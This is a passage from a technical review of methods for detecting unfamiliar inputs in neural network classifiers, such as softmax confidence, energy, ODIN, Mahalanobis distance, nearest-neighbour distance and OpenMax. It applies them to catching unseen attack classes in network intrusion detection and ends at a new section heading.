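Softmax confidence has nonetheless been a respectable baseline for a decade. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed it as a simple standard for later methods to beat, and tested it on images, text and speech. They found the confidence values themselves misleading, since a classifier of handwritten digits averaged 91% confidence on random noise. But real digits usually scored even higher, and because detection depends only on how inputs rank, confidence still separated digits from noise with an AUROC of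 0.90.

The results were weaker where the new data resembled the old. A classifier trained on 15 online discussion groups separated them from five other groups with an AUROC of 0.75. A program trained on the Wall Street Journal to label parts of speech had an AUROC of 0.80 against tweets but only 0.61 against blog posts, which are closer in style to a newspaper.

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, asked why the baseline works as well as it does. They note that its AUROC ranges from 0.75 to 0.99 across common image benchmarks, and that methods designed specifically to capture uncertainty typically add only 0.01 to 0.05. Their explanation begins by rewriting each logit. If z is the embedding, w_k the weights for class k and θ_k the angle between them, then, ignoring the constant term,

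logit of class k = |w_k| × |z| × cos θ_k.

A deep network learns to extract features that distinguish its training classes and to discard the rest. An unfamiliar image usually has fewer of these features, so |z| is small, or has them in odd combinations, so z doesn't point towards any one class. Either one tends to bring the logits closer together and lower the confidence.

This also requires the network to spread its classes evenly, leaving plenty of low-confidence space between them. Pearce and colleagues tested this by fixing the final-layer weights in various arrangements before training. All the networks classified digits with about 99.5% accuracy, but only evenly spread weights, or weights the network could learn for itself, gave a high AUROC for telling digits from pictures of clothing.

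In another experiment, researchers showed a trained network about 100 million random black-and-white patterns. The patterns it classified with the highest confidence all had features that resembled digits, which supports the idea that a deep network filters out most unfamiliar inputs.

They reply to Hein and colleagues that magnifying an input's values is the obvious way to create outliers when there are only a few features, but has no real counterpart among images, which have many pixels and a fixed range of brightness. This argument is less reassuring for network traffic, because flow records in many systems have a few dozen features at most, and several are unbounded. The classifier also has less opportunity to learn its own filter, because an engineer has already summarised the packets.

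AUROC can also make a weak detector look good. Many researchers set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then report the share of unfamiliar inputs that it also accepts. They call this share FPR@95 because they count an accepted unfamiliar input as a false positive. In attack detection, this is the miss rate at a 5% false alarm rate, and random guessing would miss 95%. In one of Hein and colleagues' tests, a classifier of everyday objects separated its own test images from photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.85, but its miss rate was 78%.

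### Uncertainty about the label is not uncertainty about the source

Li and colleagues argue that these failures occur because the classifier only chooses among known classes. Its softmax confidence measures label uncertainty, which is doubt about which known class fits an input. They distinguish this from OOD uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the input comes from the training distribution. Either kind can be high when the other is low.

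A familiar input can have an ambiguous label. An employee who mistypes a password four times produces flows that look partly like a normal login and partly like password guessing. Both patterns are in the training data, so low confidence is correct, but the traffic isn't new. Li and colleagues found the same ambiguity in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where many images show objects from several classes. When they compared only these images with unfamiliar ones, the AUROC fell to about 0.6.

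One known label can also fit an unfamiliar input clearly better than the others, as with the SYN flood. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then tested it on images of dogs. It labelled many of the dogs as trucks, with confidences that overlapped entirely with those for real trucks.

The larger test used 14 image models trained or adapted to classify ImageNet, and three sets of unfamiliar images: textures, plants and animals, and objects from classes that ImageNet's standard version leaves out. Softmax confidence had an average miss rate of 66.5% across all models and sets. Three other scores computed from the logits also missed more than 60%. Softmax confidence missed fewer images with better models, but its miss rate was still high. On the left-out objects, it was 77% with ResNet-50, a standard network, and 56% with the largest model, which had learned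 from images across the internet.

Li and colleagues repeated the test on text using BART, a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BART was right 96.3% of the time on familiar text. Softmax confidence missed 95.6% of sentence pairs drawn from image captions, which is no better than guessing, and 82.6% of those adapted from questions about Wikipedia.

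The image-caption result is weaker evidence against softmax confidence than it looks. Those pairs have the same three possible labels as the training data, so the shift is mostly covariate, and a model that still answers correctly has good reason to be confident. Similarly, a network detector shouldn't raise an alarm over harmless traffic that has drifted but is still easy to classify. It should flag a new class of attack, for which the left-out ImageNet objects are the closer analogy.

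Replacing softmax with a score based on the embedding doesn't solve the problem. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The embeddings of dogs overlapped almost completely with those of cats, because training had never required the network to tell them apart. A common measure of distance between embeddings separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. Similarly, a flow classifier that can separate port scans from web visits by reply size alone doesn't have to represent timing, so the embedding of an attack with ordinary reply sizes but strange timing could fall among those of web visits.

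Even when the embedding contains the relevant information, a detector may be unable to identify which directions in the embedding carry it. With the large image models, choosing the most useful directions for each set of unfamiliar images raised the AUROC of the same distance measure by more than 0.10 on average. But the best directions for one set made detection worse on others, and finding them required examples of the unfamiliar images the detector was supposed to find.

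### Replies and new evidence in 2026

The most direct reply, *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), supports the argument but shows that a faulty benchmark can make a detector look worse than it is. On a collection of scanned documents, one detector had an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing. The "unfamiliar" class was memos, which had been in the training data, so the detector was right to treat them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911. Some reported failures may therefore be mistakes in the test, although a check of 24 standard benchmark pairs raised only one warning, for a pair that Balachandran considers genuinely hard.

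Even after the correction, no detector fitted only to familiar inputs matched a simple classifier that had labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. That classifier separated the two with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00 across 19 corrected tests. This agrees with Li and colleagues, who used the same kind of classifier in their comparison. The model contained the information needed to separate the inputs, but the detectors could not identify which part of it mattered.

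Newer scoring formulas do not appear to have solved the problem in later image tests. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes its unfamiliar images from ImageNet's own validation set, so they are similar in style to the familiar ones. Every supervised model accepted most of the unfamiliar images at the usual threshold, whichever of the 21 detectors was used.

Low confidence can also come from an ordinary mistake on a familiar input. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50. The detectors were roughly 10% worse at separating unfamiliar images from misclassified familiar ones than from correctly classified ones, and the gap was largest for scores based on confidence. Detection improved with classification accuracy up to a point, then declined, so the most accurate traffic classifier may not be the best novelty detector. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026)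 finds that low-confidence mistakes on known classes overlap in score with unfamiliar inputs, and that errors in the training labels can make the two harder to tell apart.

Softmax confidence is still useful for inputs that resemble the training data. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), a study of brain recordings, concludes that softmax confidence is unsuitable for detecting unfamiliar recordings but helps predict how accurate the model will be on familiar ones. It recommends combining softmax confidence with a novelty score. A traffic detector could first use a novelty score to pick out flows unlike the training data, then use softmax confidence to choose which of the remaining labels an analyst should check.

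### Calibration and ensembles

The simplest fix to try is temperature scaling, which makes confidence less extreme by dividing every logit by a number T before applying softmax. With T = 2, the small classifier's confidence falls from 0.98 to 0.86 on the SYN flood and from 0.87 to 0.67 on the web visit, so it is still more confident about the unknown attack than about the ordinary visit. In the one-feature example, setting T to 5 only means that a flow has to be five times as far out to reach the same confidence.

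Engineers use temperature scaling to calibrate a classifier, which means matching its confidence to its accuracy. If a well-calibrated classifier labels 1,000 validation flows "port scan" with 0.98 confidence, about 980 of them should be port scans. But the validation flows come from the known classes, so an operator can't use them to judge the classifier's confidence on SYN floods, which it wasn't trained on. Rashid and colleagues note that calibration methods do not resolve overconfidence on unfamiliar data. Pearce and colleagues found that temperature scaling can also restore differences between confidences that the computer had rounded to exactly 1, which is a smaller benefit.

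Ensembles address a different kind of doubt. An engineer trains several networks from different random starting points and averages their probabilities. If one network gives a flow a 99% chance of being a port scan and another gives it a 99% chance of being benign, the average is close to 50%, and the disagreement shows that the training data did not settle the matter. Bayesian methods extend this idea to a whole distribution of plausible networks. They split the total uncertainty into two parts:

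uncertainty of the averaged prediction = average uncertainty of each network + disagreement between networks.

Researchers call the disagreement epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that more data could reduce. It can expose unfamiliar inputs that the networks classify differently. But all the networks are limited to the same known classes, so if a SYN flood resembles a port scan on every feature they use, they will all label it a port scan with high confidence.

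Li and colleagues add that disagreement shrinks as the training set grows. Unlimited familiar data would remove all uncertainty about the model's parameters, but unfamiliar inputs would still exist. They illustrated this with a Bayesian final layer that classified images as aeroplanes, dogs or trucks. As they added training data, the model became worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, until it did little better than a single ordinary network.

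The experiment is convincing for a final layer on fixed features, because enough data determines such a layer's output for every input. It is weaker evidence against ensembles of whole networks, because a flexible network can fit the familiar data perfectly and still behave in many different ways elsewhere. Separately trained networks may therefore still give different outputs for unfamiliar inputs. Ensembles are probably worth the extra computation when a small improvement matters, but agreement among the networks doesn't prove that a flow is familiar.

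### Training on outliers

Outlier exposure changes the training itself. Alongside the labelled flows, the engineer supplies examples of other data and trains the network to give every known class an equal probability on them. The loss is

average loss on known flows + λ × average loss on outliers,

where λ sets the weight of the outliers. With three known classes, the target for each outlier is one third for each class.

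Hein and colleagues tried a version that needs no collection of outliers. They generated noise images, altered each one slightly to make the network as confident as possible, and trained the network to be uncertain about the result. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the miss rate on house numbers fell from 78% to 12% with no loss of accuracy. For one trained on CIFAR-100, a similar set with different classes, the miss rate barely changed, from 71.5% to 71.1%. Magnifying noise could still produce 99.9% confidence after this training, but the median multiplier needed rose from 8 to 45.

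Real outliers can work better, as long as they resemble the inputs the detector will receive. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with varied photographs as outliers. This improved detection on most of the other image sets but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs.

Outlier exposure also reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% when Li and colleagues tested it on familiar objects in altered or unfamiliar styles. These images correspond roughly to benign drift in network traffic. Training a traffic classifier this way might make new attacks easier to catch, but it might also make the classifier less certain about web visits after a browser update, which would increase false alarms.

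### Adding a class for "unknown"

An engineer can give the outliers their own class instead of training the classifier to spread probability evenly over the known classes. The classifier can then label traffic as "none of these". This method also depends on the choice of examples, as in Li and colleagues' test with cups and skyscrapers. An "unknown" class trained on SYN floods may catch other kinds of flood but miss a login with a stolen password.

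An ordinary extra class doesn't reliably solve the problem of distant inputs either, because its logit is also linear far from the data and another class may have a larger slope. Rashid and colleagues fix this by making the extra logit depend on the square of the embedding:

z_unknown = Σ_i w_i G_i(x)² + b,

where G_i(x) is the i-th number in the embedding and every weight w_i is positive. A square eventually outgrows any linear function. In the one-feature example, suppose the unknown class has the logit x²/2 − 3:

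| x | Confidence in "attack" without the extra class | With the extra class | Probability of "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.999999998 | almost 0 | almost 1 |

Rashid and colleagues prove that this construction prevents arbitrarily high confidence in any known class, and that in ReLU networks the unknown class gets the highest probability far from the training data in almost every direction. Their experiments separate this benefit from that of training on outliers. They made distant inputs by multiplying random noise by 10,000 or shifting it 10,000 units in a random direction. Standard training missed at least 99.4% of these inputs on every dataset, and the squared logit missed none. An ordinary unknown class gave inconsistent results. With handwritten digits as the familiar data, it missed none of the multiplied noise but 99.9%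 of the shifted noise.

The results were different for more realistic unfamiliar images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the model with standard training missed 51% of them, the one with an ordinary unknown class missed 5.7%, and the one with the squared version missed 6.0%. Both models with an extra class had trained on the same 300,000 outlier images, which seem to account for nearly all of the improvement over standard training. The squared logit is therefore a good safeguard against extremely large feature values, but an engineer still needs relevant outliers to catch attacks closer to normal traffic.

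### Perturbing the classifier's weights

The more recent *Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how a prediction changes when the network is disturbed. The paper tests this method on three datasets of traffic from industrial control systems, which run equipment such as pumps and valves. It treats a randomly chosen half of the classes in each dataset as unknown.

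Zhao and colleagues' method makes seven or nine copies of a trained classifier and adds random noise to the weights of each. It averages the copies' probabilities for a flow and measures how far this average is from the original prediction, after converting each probability p to log(p / (1 − p)). They report that known flows shifted more than unknown flows, contrary to what one might expect, because the changes for unknown flows tended to cancel out in the average. The method therefore marks a flow as unknown when this distance is small.

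This step alone could not handle unknown classes that overlapped with known ones, so Zhao and colleagues added two more. They used the flows already marked as unknown as pseudo-labelled examples to train a second classifier, which searched the remaining traffic for similar flows. A decision tree then repeated the search with the enlarged set of examples. The table gives the overall accuracy, which counts both correct labels for known classes and correct rejections of unknown ones:

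| Dataset | Perturbation alone | Full method | Unknown flows caught by the full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCADA | 71.96% | 99.96% | 100% |
| GAS | 72.96% | 95.27% | 88.74% |
| ELECTRA | 99.65% | 99.66% | 100% |

On two of the three datasets, then, most of the success came from learning what the unknown traffic looked like after some of it had arrived. This requires a batch of traffic with enough unknown flows to learn from, and the first few must be easy to recognise. A single new attack hidden among millions of ordinary flows would provide much less to learn from.

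The perturbation score may also be closer to ordinary confidence than it appears. On SCADA, the added noise had a standard deviation four times that of the weights. Noise that large probably obscures most of what the network learned, so the score would mainly reflect how extreme the original prediction was. The best noise level on GAS was more than ten times smaller.

Zhao and colleagues chose these noise levels and the score threshold separately for each dataset, using validation data that included a fifth of the flows from the "unknown" classes. An operator has no examples of a new attack to tune on, so the method would probably be less accurate in use than reported.

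## Adding a novelty score to a trained classifier

An operator who already runs a traffic classifier can compute a novelty score from its logits or embedding without retraining it. The classifier still chooses the label, and the operator uses the score to decide whether an analyst should check the flow. Researchers developed most of these scores for images, so the published results are weak evidence of how well the scores work on traffic.

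### Energy

The energy score keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the energy of an input as

E(x) = −T log Σ_k exp(z_k / T),

usually with T = 1. A higher energy should mean a less familiar input. For the web visit in the first example, the exponentials added up to 23.172, so the energy is −log 23.172, or −3.1. If every logit were 100 lower, the softmax confidence would still be 0.867, but the energy would be 96.9.

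With T = 1, the logarithm of softmax confidence equals the energy plus the largest logit. Liu and colleagues argue that adding the largest logit makes detection worse, because familiar inputs tend to have low energy and a high largest logit, which partly cancel. In one of their examples, a familiar photograph and an unfamiliar picture of a house number had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.2 and −7.1. Across six sets of unfamiliar images, using energy instead of confidence reduced the average miss rate at a 5% false alarm rate from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose by only 0.01, and AUROC fell on the texture and house-number sets.

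The energy score is computed from the logits alone, with no stored data and no settings to tune, but it relies on familiar inputs having low energy, which training doesn't guarantee. Liu and colleagues point out that cross-entropy raises the logit of the correct class, which lowers the energy. But the loss does not fix the overall level of the logits. Energy also falls as the largest logit grows, so a flow far from the training data can look very familiar if it produces a large logit.

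### ODIN

ODIN, from Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, keeps softmax confidence but changes both the temperature and the input:

1. Divide the logits by a large temperature T, often 1,000, and apply softmax. Call the largest probability S(x; T).
2. Calculate how log S would change if each input feature increased slightly.
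3. Move every feature by a small fixed amount ε in the direction that raises S: x′ = x + ε sign(∇ log S(x; T)).
4. Run x′ through the classifier and flag the input if S(x′; T) is below a threshold.

At a high temperature T, S is close to (1/K)[1 + (z_max − z_mean)/T], where K is the number of classes, so S ranks inputs by how far their largest logit exceeds their mean logit. The small step in the third stage helps because it tends to raise confidence more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones.

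In Liang and colleagues' main example, ODIN cut the miss rate from 34.7% to 4.3%. They tuned T and ε separately for each unfamiliar dataset, on 1,000 of its images, but report that the choice of tuning images mattered little. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) changes the search for ε so that it needs only familiar data.

The fixed step suits pixels, which all have the same scale and meaning. In a flow record, the same step could add a fraction of a packet or give a yes-or-no port field a value between yes and no.

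Neither energy nor ODIN helps with the small classifier's mistakes. The table also includes a modest data theft, in which the client sends 34 packets over 3 seconds and the server returns 21,400 bytes. The classifier's logits for this flow are 10.4 for benign, 2.7 for password guessing and −7.5 for port scan.

| Flow | Softmax confidence | Energy | ODIN at T = 1,000, without the step |
|---|---|---|---|
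| Web visit | 0.867 | −3.1 | 0.3340 |
| SYN flood | 0.98 | −4.0 | 0.3345 |
| Data theft | 0.9995 | −10.4 | 0.3362 |

All three scores rank both attacks as more familiar than the web visit.

### Mahalanobis distance

An operator can instead measure how far a flow's embedding lies from those of the training flows. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, assume that the embeddings of each class form a bell-shaped cloud. They calculate a mean μ_c for each class and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which records how widely the embeddings spread in each direction. The score for an input with embedding f(x) is the squared distance to the nearest class, adjusted for that spread:

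M(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

Suppose embeddings have a variance of 4 in one direction and 0.25 in a second, with no correlation between them. A flow 2 units from the nearest mean along the first direction scores 2²/4 = 1, while a flow 2 units away along the second scores 2²/0.25 = 16.

Lee and colleagues add a small step to the input, as in ODIN, to bring it closer to the nearest class. They also combine distances from several layers of the network, using weights fitted on validation data. Much of the method's success comes from these additions. When the unfamiliar images were house numbers, the plain distance caught 55% of them at a 5% false alarm rate, compared with 32% for softmax confidence and 87% for ODIN. Adding the input step raised the 55% to 92%, and also combining layers raised it to 96%.

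The usual problem is that a class doesn't form a single cluster. The mean of benign traffic may lie in the empty space between nightly backups and name lookups, and a flow at that point would have a distance of zero. The shared covariance also fits poorly when benign traffic varies far more than port scans do.

*MM++* (2026) reviews two of the later variants. Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a background distance, and Mahalanobis++ first rescales every embedding to the same length.

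### Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, drop the assumption about the shape of the data. They store the embeddings of the training set, measure the distance from a new embedding z to every stored one, and sort the results. The score is the k-th smallest distance:

r_k(z) = ‖z − z_(k)‖.

With k above 1, a single mislabelled attack in the training data cannot make similar attacks look familiar.

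As a worked example, take k = 3 and use the small classifier's three scaled features as the embedding. The web visit is then at (−0.5, 0.5, 1.0) and the data theft at (0, 3, 4). Suppose the training set has five benign flows:

| Training flow (duration, client packets, server bytes) | Distance from web visit | Distance from data theft |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.71 | 4.24 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1.22 | 4.47 |
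| (1, 1, 2) | 1.87 | 3.00 |
| (−1, 0, 1) | 0.71 | 4.36 |
| (−1, 1, 1) | 0.71 | 3.74 |

For instance, the distance from the theft to (1, 1, 2) is √(1² + 2² + 2²) = 3. The third-smallest distance is 0.71 for the web visit and 4.24 for the theft, so any threshold between them flags only the theft, which the classifier had labeled benign with almost total confidence.

Sun and colleagues first divide each embedding by its length, which reduced the miss rate on ImageNet by 61 percentage points. Familiar images tend to have longer embeddings than unfamiliar ones, so without rescaling, the embeddings of familiar images can lie far apart. In the example above, the same step would make the theft hard to distinguish from the web visit. The third-smallest distance would be 0.61 for the web visit and 0.63 for the theft, because the theft is unusual mainly in its size. An engineer should therefore test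 the score with and without rescaling.

On an ordinary ImageNet classifier, the nearest-neighbour score missed 55% of unfamiliar images, compared with 58% for energy and 87% for Mahalanobis distance, although energy had a slightly higher AUROC. Sun and colleagues got almost the same result when they kept only 1% of the training images and reduced k in proportion.

The score has two typical failures on network traffic. If a monthly backup has produced only ten training flows and k is 25, at least 15 of its nearest neighbours belong to other activities, so the backup may cause a false alarm every month. The score also cannot detect a difference that the embedding does not capture. A port scan with one packet, zero duration and a 60-byte reply lies only 0.015 from the SYN flood in the example, so a detector that used only these features and was trained on such scans would not flag the flood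 as new.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training method that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally leave every unit on once training has finished. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, keep dropout running, pass each input through the network T times, and look at how the outputs vary. (T here is a number of passes, not a temperature.) If p_t is the probability of a class on pass t, then

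mean = (1/T) Σ_t p_t and variance = (1/T) Σ_t p_t² − mean².

Suppose four passes give a flow "port scan" probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.98. Their standard deviation is 0.007, so the flow looks familiar. If the probabilities were instead 0.95, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.35, the standard deviation would be 0.28 and the flow would look unfamiliar.

The method requires a network trained with dropout, and it multiplies the computation by T, although the passes can run in parallel. It approximates a Bayesian ensemble and shares its weakness, since all the passes can give the same wrong label.

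### OpenMax

OpenMax, from Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, adds an "unknown" class after training. Its setup has two steps:

1. For each class, average the logit vectors of the training inputs that the classifier labelled correctly.
2. Measure how far each of those inputs lies from the average, and fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances. Statisticians use this distribution to model extreme values. Its cumulative form is F(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ)/λ)^κ), where τ, λ and κ set its position, width and shape.

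For a new input, OpenMax takes the α classes with the highest logits. It calculates the distance d_i to the average of the class in position i and multiplies that class's logit by

ω_i = 1 − [(α − i)/α] F_i(d_i).

The total amount removed from the known classes' logits, Σ_i z_i(1 − ω_i), becomes the logit of the unknown class. The detector then applies softmax to all the classes and rejects the input if the unknown class has the highest probability or if the highest probability is too low.

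The SYN flood had a port-scan logit of 4.0. If α = 3 and F is 0.9 for that class, then ω is 1 − (2/3) × 0.9 = 0.4. The port-scan logit falls to 1.6 and the unknown class gets 2.4. If we ignore the much smaller corrections to the other classes, the probability of "unknown" is about 0.65, so OpenMax rejects the flow. If F were 0.1, OpenMax would keep the port-scan label.

Bendale and Boult's text uses the cumulative distribution F, but their printed algorithm has only the exponential term. Implementing the algorithm as printed would make inputs near the class average look the most unknown.

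On 80,000 images, OpenMax improved the F-measure, which combines precision and recall, by about 4.3% over a threshold on softmax confidence. Bendale and Boult fitted the Weibull distributions to the 20 largest distances. Using more distances made OpenMax reject more unknown images, but also more known ones. Bendale and Boult suggest choosing the settings with a sample of unknown images, which an operator may not have. They also warn that OpenMax is unlikely to reject close variants of known classes, such as a new kind of shark when the classifier was trained on several. A new password-guessing tool would pose a similar problem for a classifier trained on other such tools.

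### A direct test on intrusion data

Corsini and Yang tested four of these scores on unseen attack classes, together with softmax confidence and a silhouette score, which compares a flow's distances to the class centres. They did not test energy or OpenMax.

They trained a small neural network on benign traffic and three types of attack from IDS2018, a public dataset of simulated traffic, using 20 features per flow. The attacks left out of training served as the unknown ones. They repeated this in three scenarios:

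| Scenario | Attacks in training |
|---|---|
| 1 | Password guessing over FTP (a file transfer protocol), the Hulk flood, the HOIC distributed flood |
| 2 | Password guessing over SSH (a remote login protocol), the Hulk flood, a distributed web flood |
| 3 | The GoldenEye flood, a distributed UDP flood, botnet traffic |

The network classified known traffic with an F-measure above 99% in every scenario. For all methods except ODIN and Mahalanobis distance, Corsini and Yang then set thresholds that rejected 5% of the known validation traffic, including known attacks. They tuned those two methods with some attack data from outside the test, which is help that an operator facing a new attack would not have.

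They also trained a version of each network with centre loss, an extra penalty that pulls the embeddings of each class towards a common centre. The table shows the percentage of unseen attack flows that each score caught, without and with centre loss. The final column averages Corsini and Yang's rates over the 24 combinations of scenario and unseen attack, so each attack type counts equally.

| Score | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Average by attack type |
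|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 33.9 / 53.2 | 65.1 / 65.1 | 61.3 / 66.4 | 37 / 41 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 48.1 / 57.3 | 65.1 / 66.4 | 67.2 / 59.9 | 47 / 56 |
| ODIN | 20.6 / 61.6 | 51.4 / 57.2 | 58.3 / 46.6 | 33 / 32 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 20.7 / 48.5 | 32.3 / 65.1 | 33.4 / 45.2 | 44 / 65 |
| Nearest neighbour (k = 25) | 83.9 / 74.2 | 59.5 / 68.8 | 64.8 / 56.7 | 77 / 70 |
| Silhouette | 9.5 / 33.8 | 25.4 / 56.6 | 17.9 / 39.4 | 17 / 47 |

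Nearest-neighbour distance did best overall, and its lead is much larger when each attack type counts equally. The scenario totals give most weight to attacks that generate huge numbers of flows. In scenario 2, the HOIC flood made up half of the unseen attack flows. Without centre loss, the nearest-neighbour score caught only 20% of that flood and softmax confidence caught 76%, so softmax confidence had the higher total even though it did worse on most other attack types.

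Results for a single score also varied widely between attacks and scenarios. Softmax confidence caught every FTP password-guessing flow in scenario 2 and none in scenario 3. In the two scenarios where botnet traffic was unseen, softmax confidence caught none of it, while the nearest-neighbour score without centre loss caught 97% and 99%. But in scenario 1, the nearest-neighbour score caught only 1% of a denial-of-service attack on web servers that Mahalanobis distance caught completely. ODIN caught all of that attack without centre loss and none of it with centre loss. A score that does well on average may therefore still miss the next attack.

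ODIN and Mahalanobis distance did worse than image experiments had suggested, despite their extra tuning. Corsini and Yang suspect this is because both methods shift every input feature by the same fixed step, while flow features mix unbounded quantities with whole numbers and categories. Each feature may need its own step size.

Detection also depended on the labels used in training. In Corsini and Yang's tests without centre loss, merging the three known attacks into a single "malicious" class lowered the share of new attacks caught in scenario 1 from 33.9% to 8.9% for softmax confidence and from 83.9% to 73.3% for nearest-neighbour distance. A network trained to distinguish between attacks probably keeps more of the information needed to detect a new one.

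### Combining detectors

Because different scores missed different attacks, Corsini and Yang also tried raising an alarm whenever any detector did. Their largest combination had 12 detectors, one for each of the six scores on each of the two versions of the network. It caught 99.1%, 93.3% and 96.9% of unseen attack flows in the three scenarios. These totals include attacks from a second dataset, which were easier to flag partly because they came from a different computer network.

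The false alarm rate on benign traffic rose from 5% to as much as 36%, because a union includes every detector's false alarms as well as its correct detections. If 12 detectors each flagged a different 5% of benign flows, the union would flag 60%. If their mistakes were independent, it would flag 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. The observed maximum of 36% means that the detectors often flagged the same benign flows, but not often enough to keep the total low.

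A combination of three detectors did nearly as well: softmax confidence from the network with centre loss, and nearest-neighbour distance and ODIN from the network without it. It caught 96.7%, 92.3% and 95.3% of unseen attack flows, with about half as many false alarms as the full set.

These results show that the scores complement each other, but not that a union is better than its best single detector. Any single detector would also catch more attacks if its threshold allowed 36% false alarms, and Corsini and Yang do not compare the union with a single detector at that rate. A fairer test would compare them at the same total false alarm rate. An engineer who can tolerate 5% could set the threshold of each of three detectors to allow a third of that, about 1.7%, which guarantees that the union flags no more than 5% of familiar traffic like that in the validation set.

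Another option is to average the scores. *CITADEL* (2026), a system for detecting jamming of industrial wireless networks, averages energy, Mahalanobis distance and a measure of shift in the classifier's outputs, after rescaling each to lie between 0 and 1. Averaging reduces false alarms from a single erratic score, but it can also hide a correct warning, since scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 have a mean of only 0.4. It would suit attacks that raise several scores slightly, but a union would be better for attacks that only one score can detect.

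### Does the ranking hold in later tests?

Newer studies of network traffic mostly agree that distances work better than confidence, but none of those below repeats Corsini and Yang's full comparison.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *RPM-Net*, compared softmax confidence and ODIN with methods designed for unknown classes. They used two intrusion datasets, with four unseen attack classes in CICIDS2017 and three in UNSW-NB15:

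| Method | AUROC, CICIDS2017 | AUROC, UNSW-NB15 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.707 | 0.787 |
| ODIN | 0.735 | 0.817 |
| Extreme value machine | 0.960 | 0.830 |
| RPM-Net | 0.960 | 0.868 |

ODIN did slightly better than softmax confidence here but worse in all three of Corsini and Yang's scenarios without centre loss, so the ranking of these two scores is evidently unstable. The extreme value machine, which like OpenMax uses the statistics of extreme values, separated known from unknown traffic well on CICIDS2017 but correctly labelled only 55% of known traffic, averaged across classes. RPM-Net avoids that problem but requires a specially trained network, so an operator can't simply add it to an existing classifier.

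*The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (Sharma, Saini and Behl, 2026) comes closest to testing scoring rules alone, using encrypted traffic from unfamiliar applications. With thresholds that accepted the same share of known traffic, a distance-based rule wrongly accepted 34% of the unfamiliar traffic, compared with 61% for softmax confidence. This supports distance as a measure of novelty in traffic, although the unfamiliar traffic came from harmless applications rather than attacks.

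OpenMax has less support. In *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection*, Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026) describe its performance on zero-day attacks (unseen classes) as substandard. They also warn that the chosen distance measure often does not generalize to new attacks.

Some attacks are hard for neighbour-based methods in general. *Robust Anomaly Detection in Network Traffic* (2025) tests the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded a flow's surroundings are with those of its neighbours. It caught only 19% of password guessing against websites, 4% of cross-site scripting (an attack that plants code in a web page) and no SQL injection. The study's other three models also did badly on these attacks. Corsini and Yang's nearest-neighbour score did better on web attacks, catching 47% to 60% without centre loss, but this was still well below its average.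 Flow records leave out the payload, where web attacks differ most from ordinary visits. *BootOOD* (2025) reports a similar problem in image research, where scores added to a trained classifier often stop improving when unfamiliar inputs resemble known classes.

Results differ on whether tighter, better-separated classes help. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty to RPM-Net that encourages such classes, and its AUROC rose from 0.960 to 0.974 on one dataset and from 0.868 to 0.885 on the other. But Sharma and colleagues found that the better their network separated known applications, the worse it rejected unknown ones, with a correlation of −0.88. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) also argues that centre loss harms OOD detection.

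In Corsini and Yang's experiments, centre loss greatly improved the Mahalanobis and silhouette scores, which depend on each class having a representative centre. But it lowered the nearest-neighbour average from 77% to 70%, perhaps because it also pulled the embeddings of unknown attacks towards the known classes. An engineer should therefore choose the score before deciding whether to retrain the network for tighter classes.

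### Which score to try first

Nearest-neighbour distance is the best first choice for a classifier that already distinguishes several types of attack. It had the highest average in the most direct test, needs no examples of new attacks, and doesn't require benign traffic to form a single cluster. An engineer can start with k = 25, as Corsini and Yang did, and compare the results with and without rescaling the embeddings. If storage or speed is a problem, a random sample of the common traffic may be enough, but the engineer should keep every example of rare benign activity.

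The engineer should also record softmax confidence and energy, since both come from logits the classifier already computes. Either can serve as a second detector if it catches unseen attack classes that the nearest-neighbour score misses, but it must share a single false alarm allowance with that score. The next method to try is Monte Carlo dropout, if the network was trained with dropout and can handle the extra passes. ODIN is a lower priority for flow records because it takes more tuning and its advantage over softmax confidence is small and inconsistent.

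Customers can't access the embedding in some commercial classifiers. Energy is then the easiest score to try if the logits are available, and softmax confidence is the fallback if the product outputs only probabilities.

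## Choosing what to train on: normal traffic only, or known attacks as well

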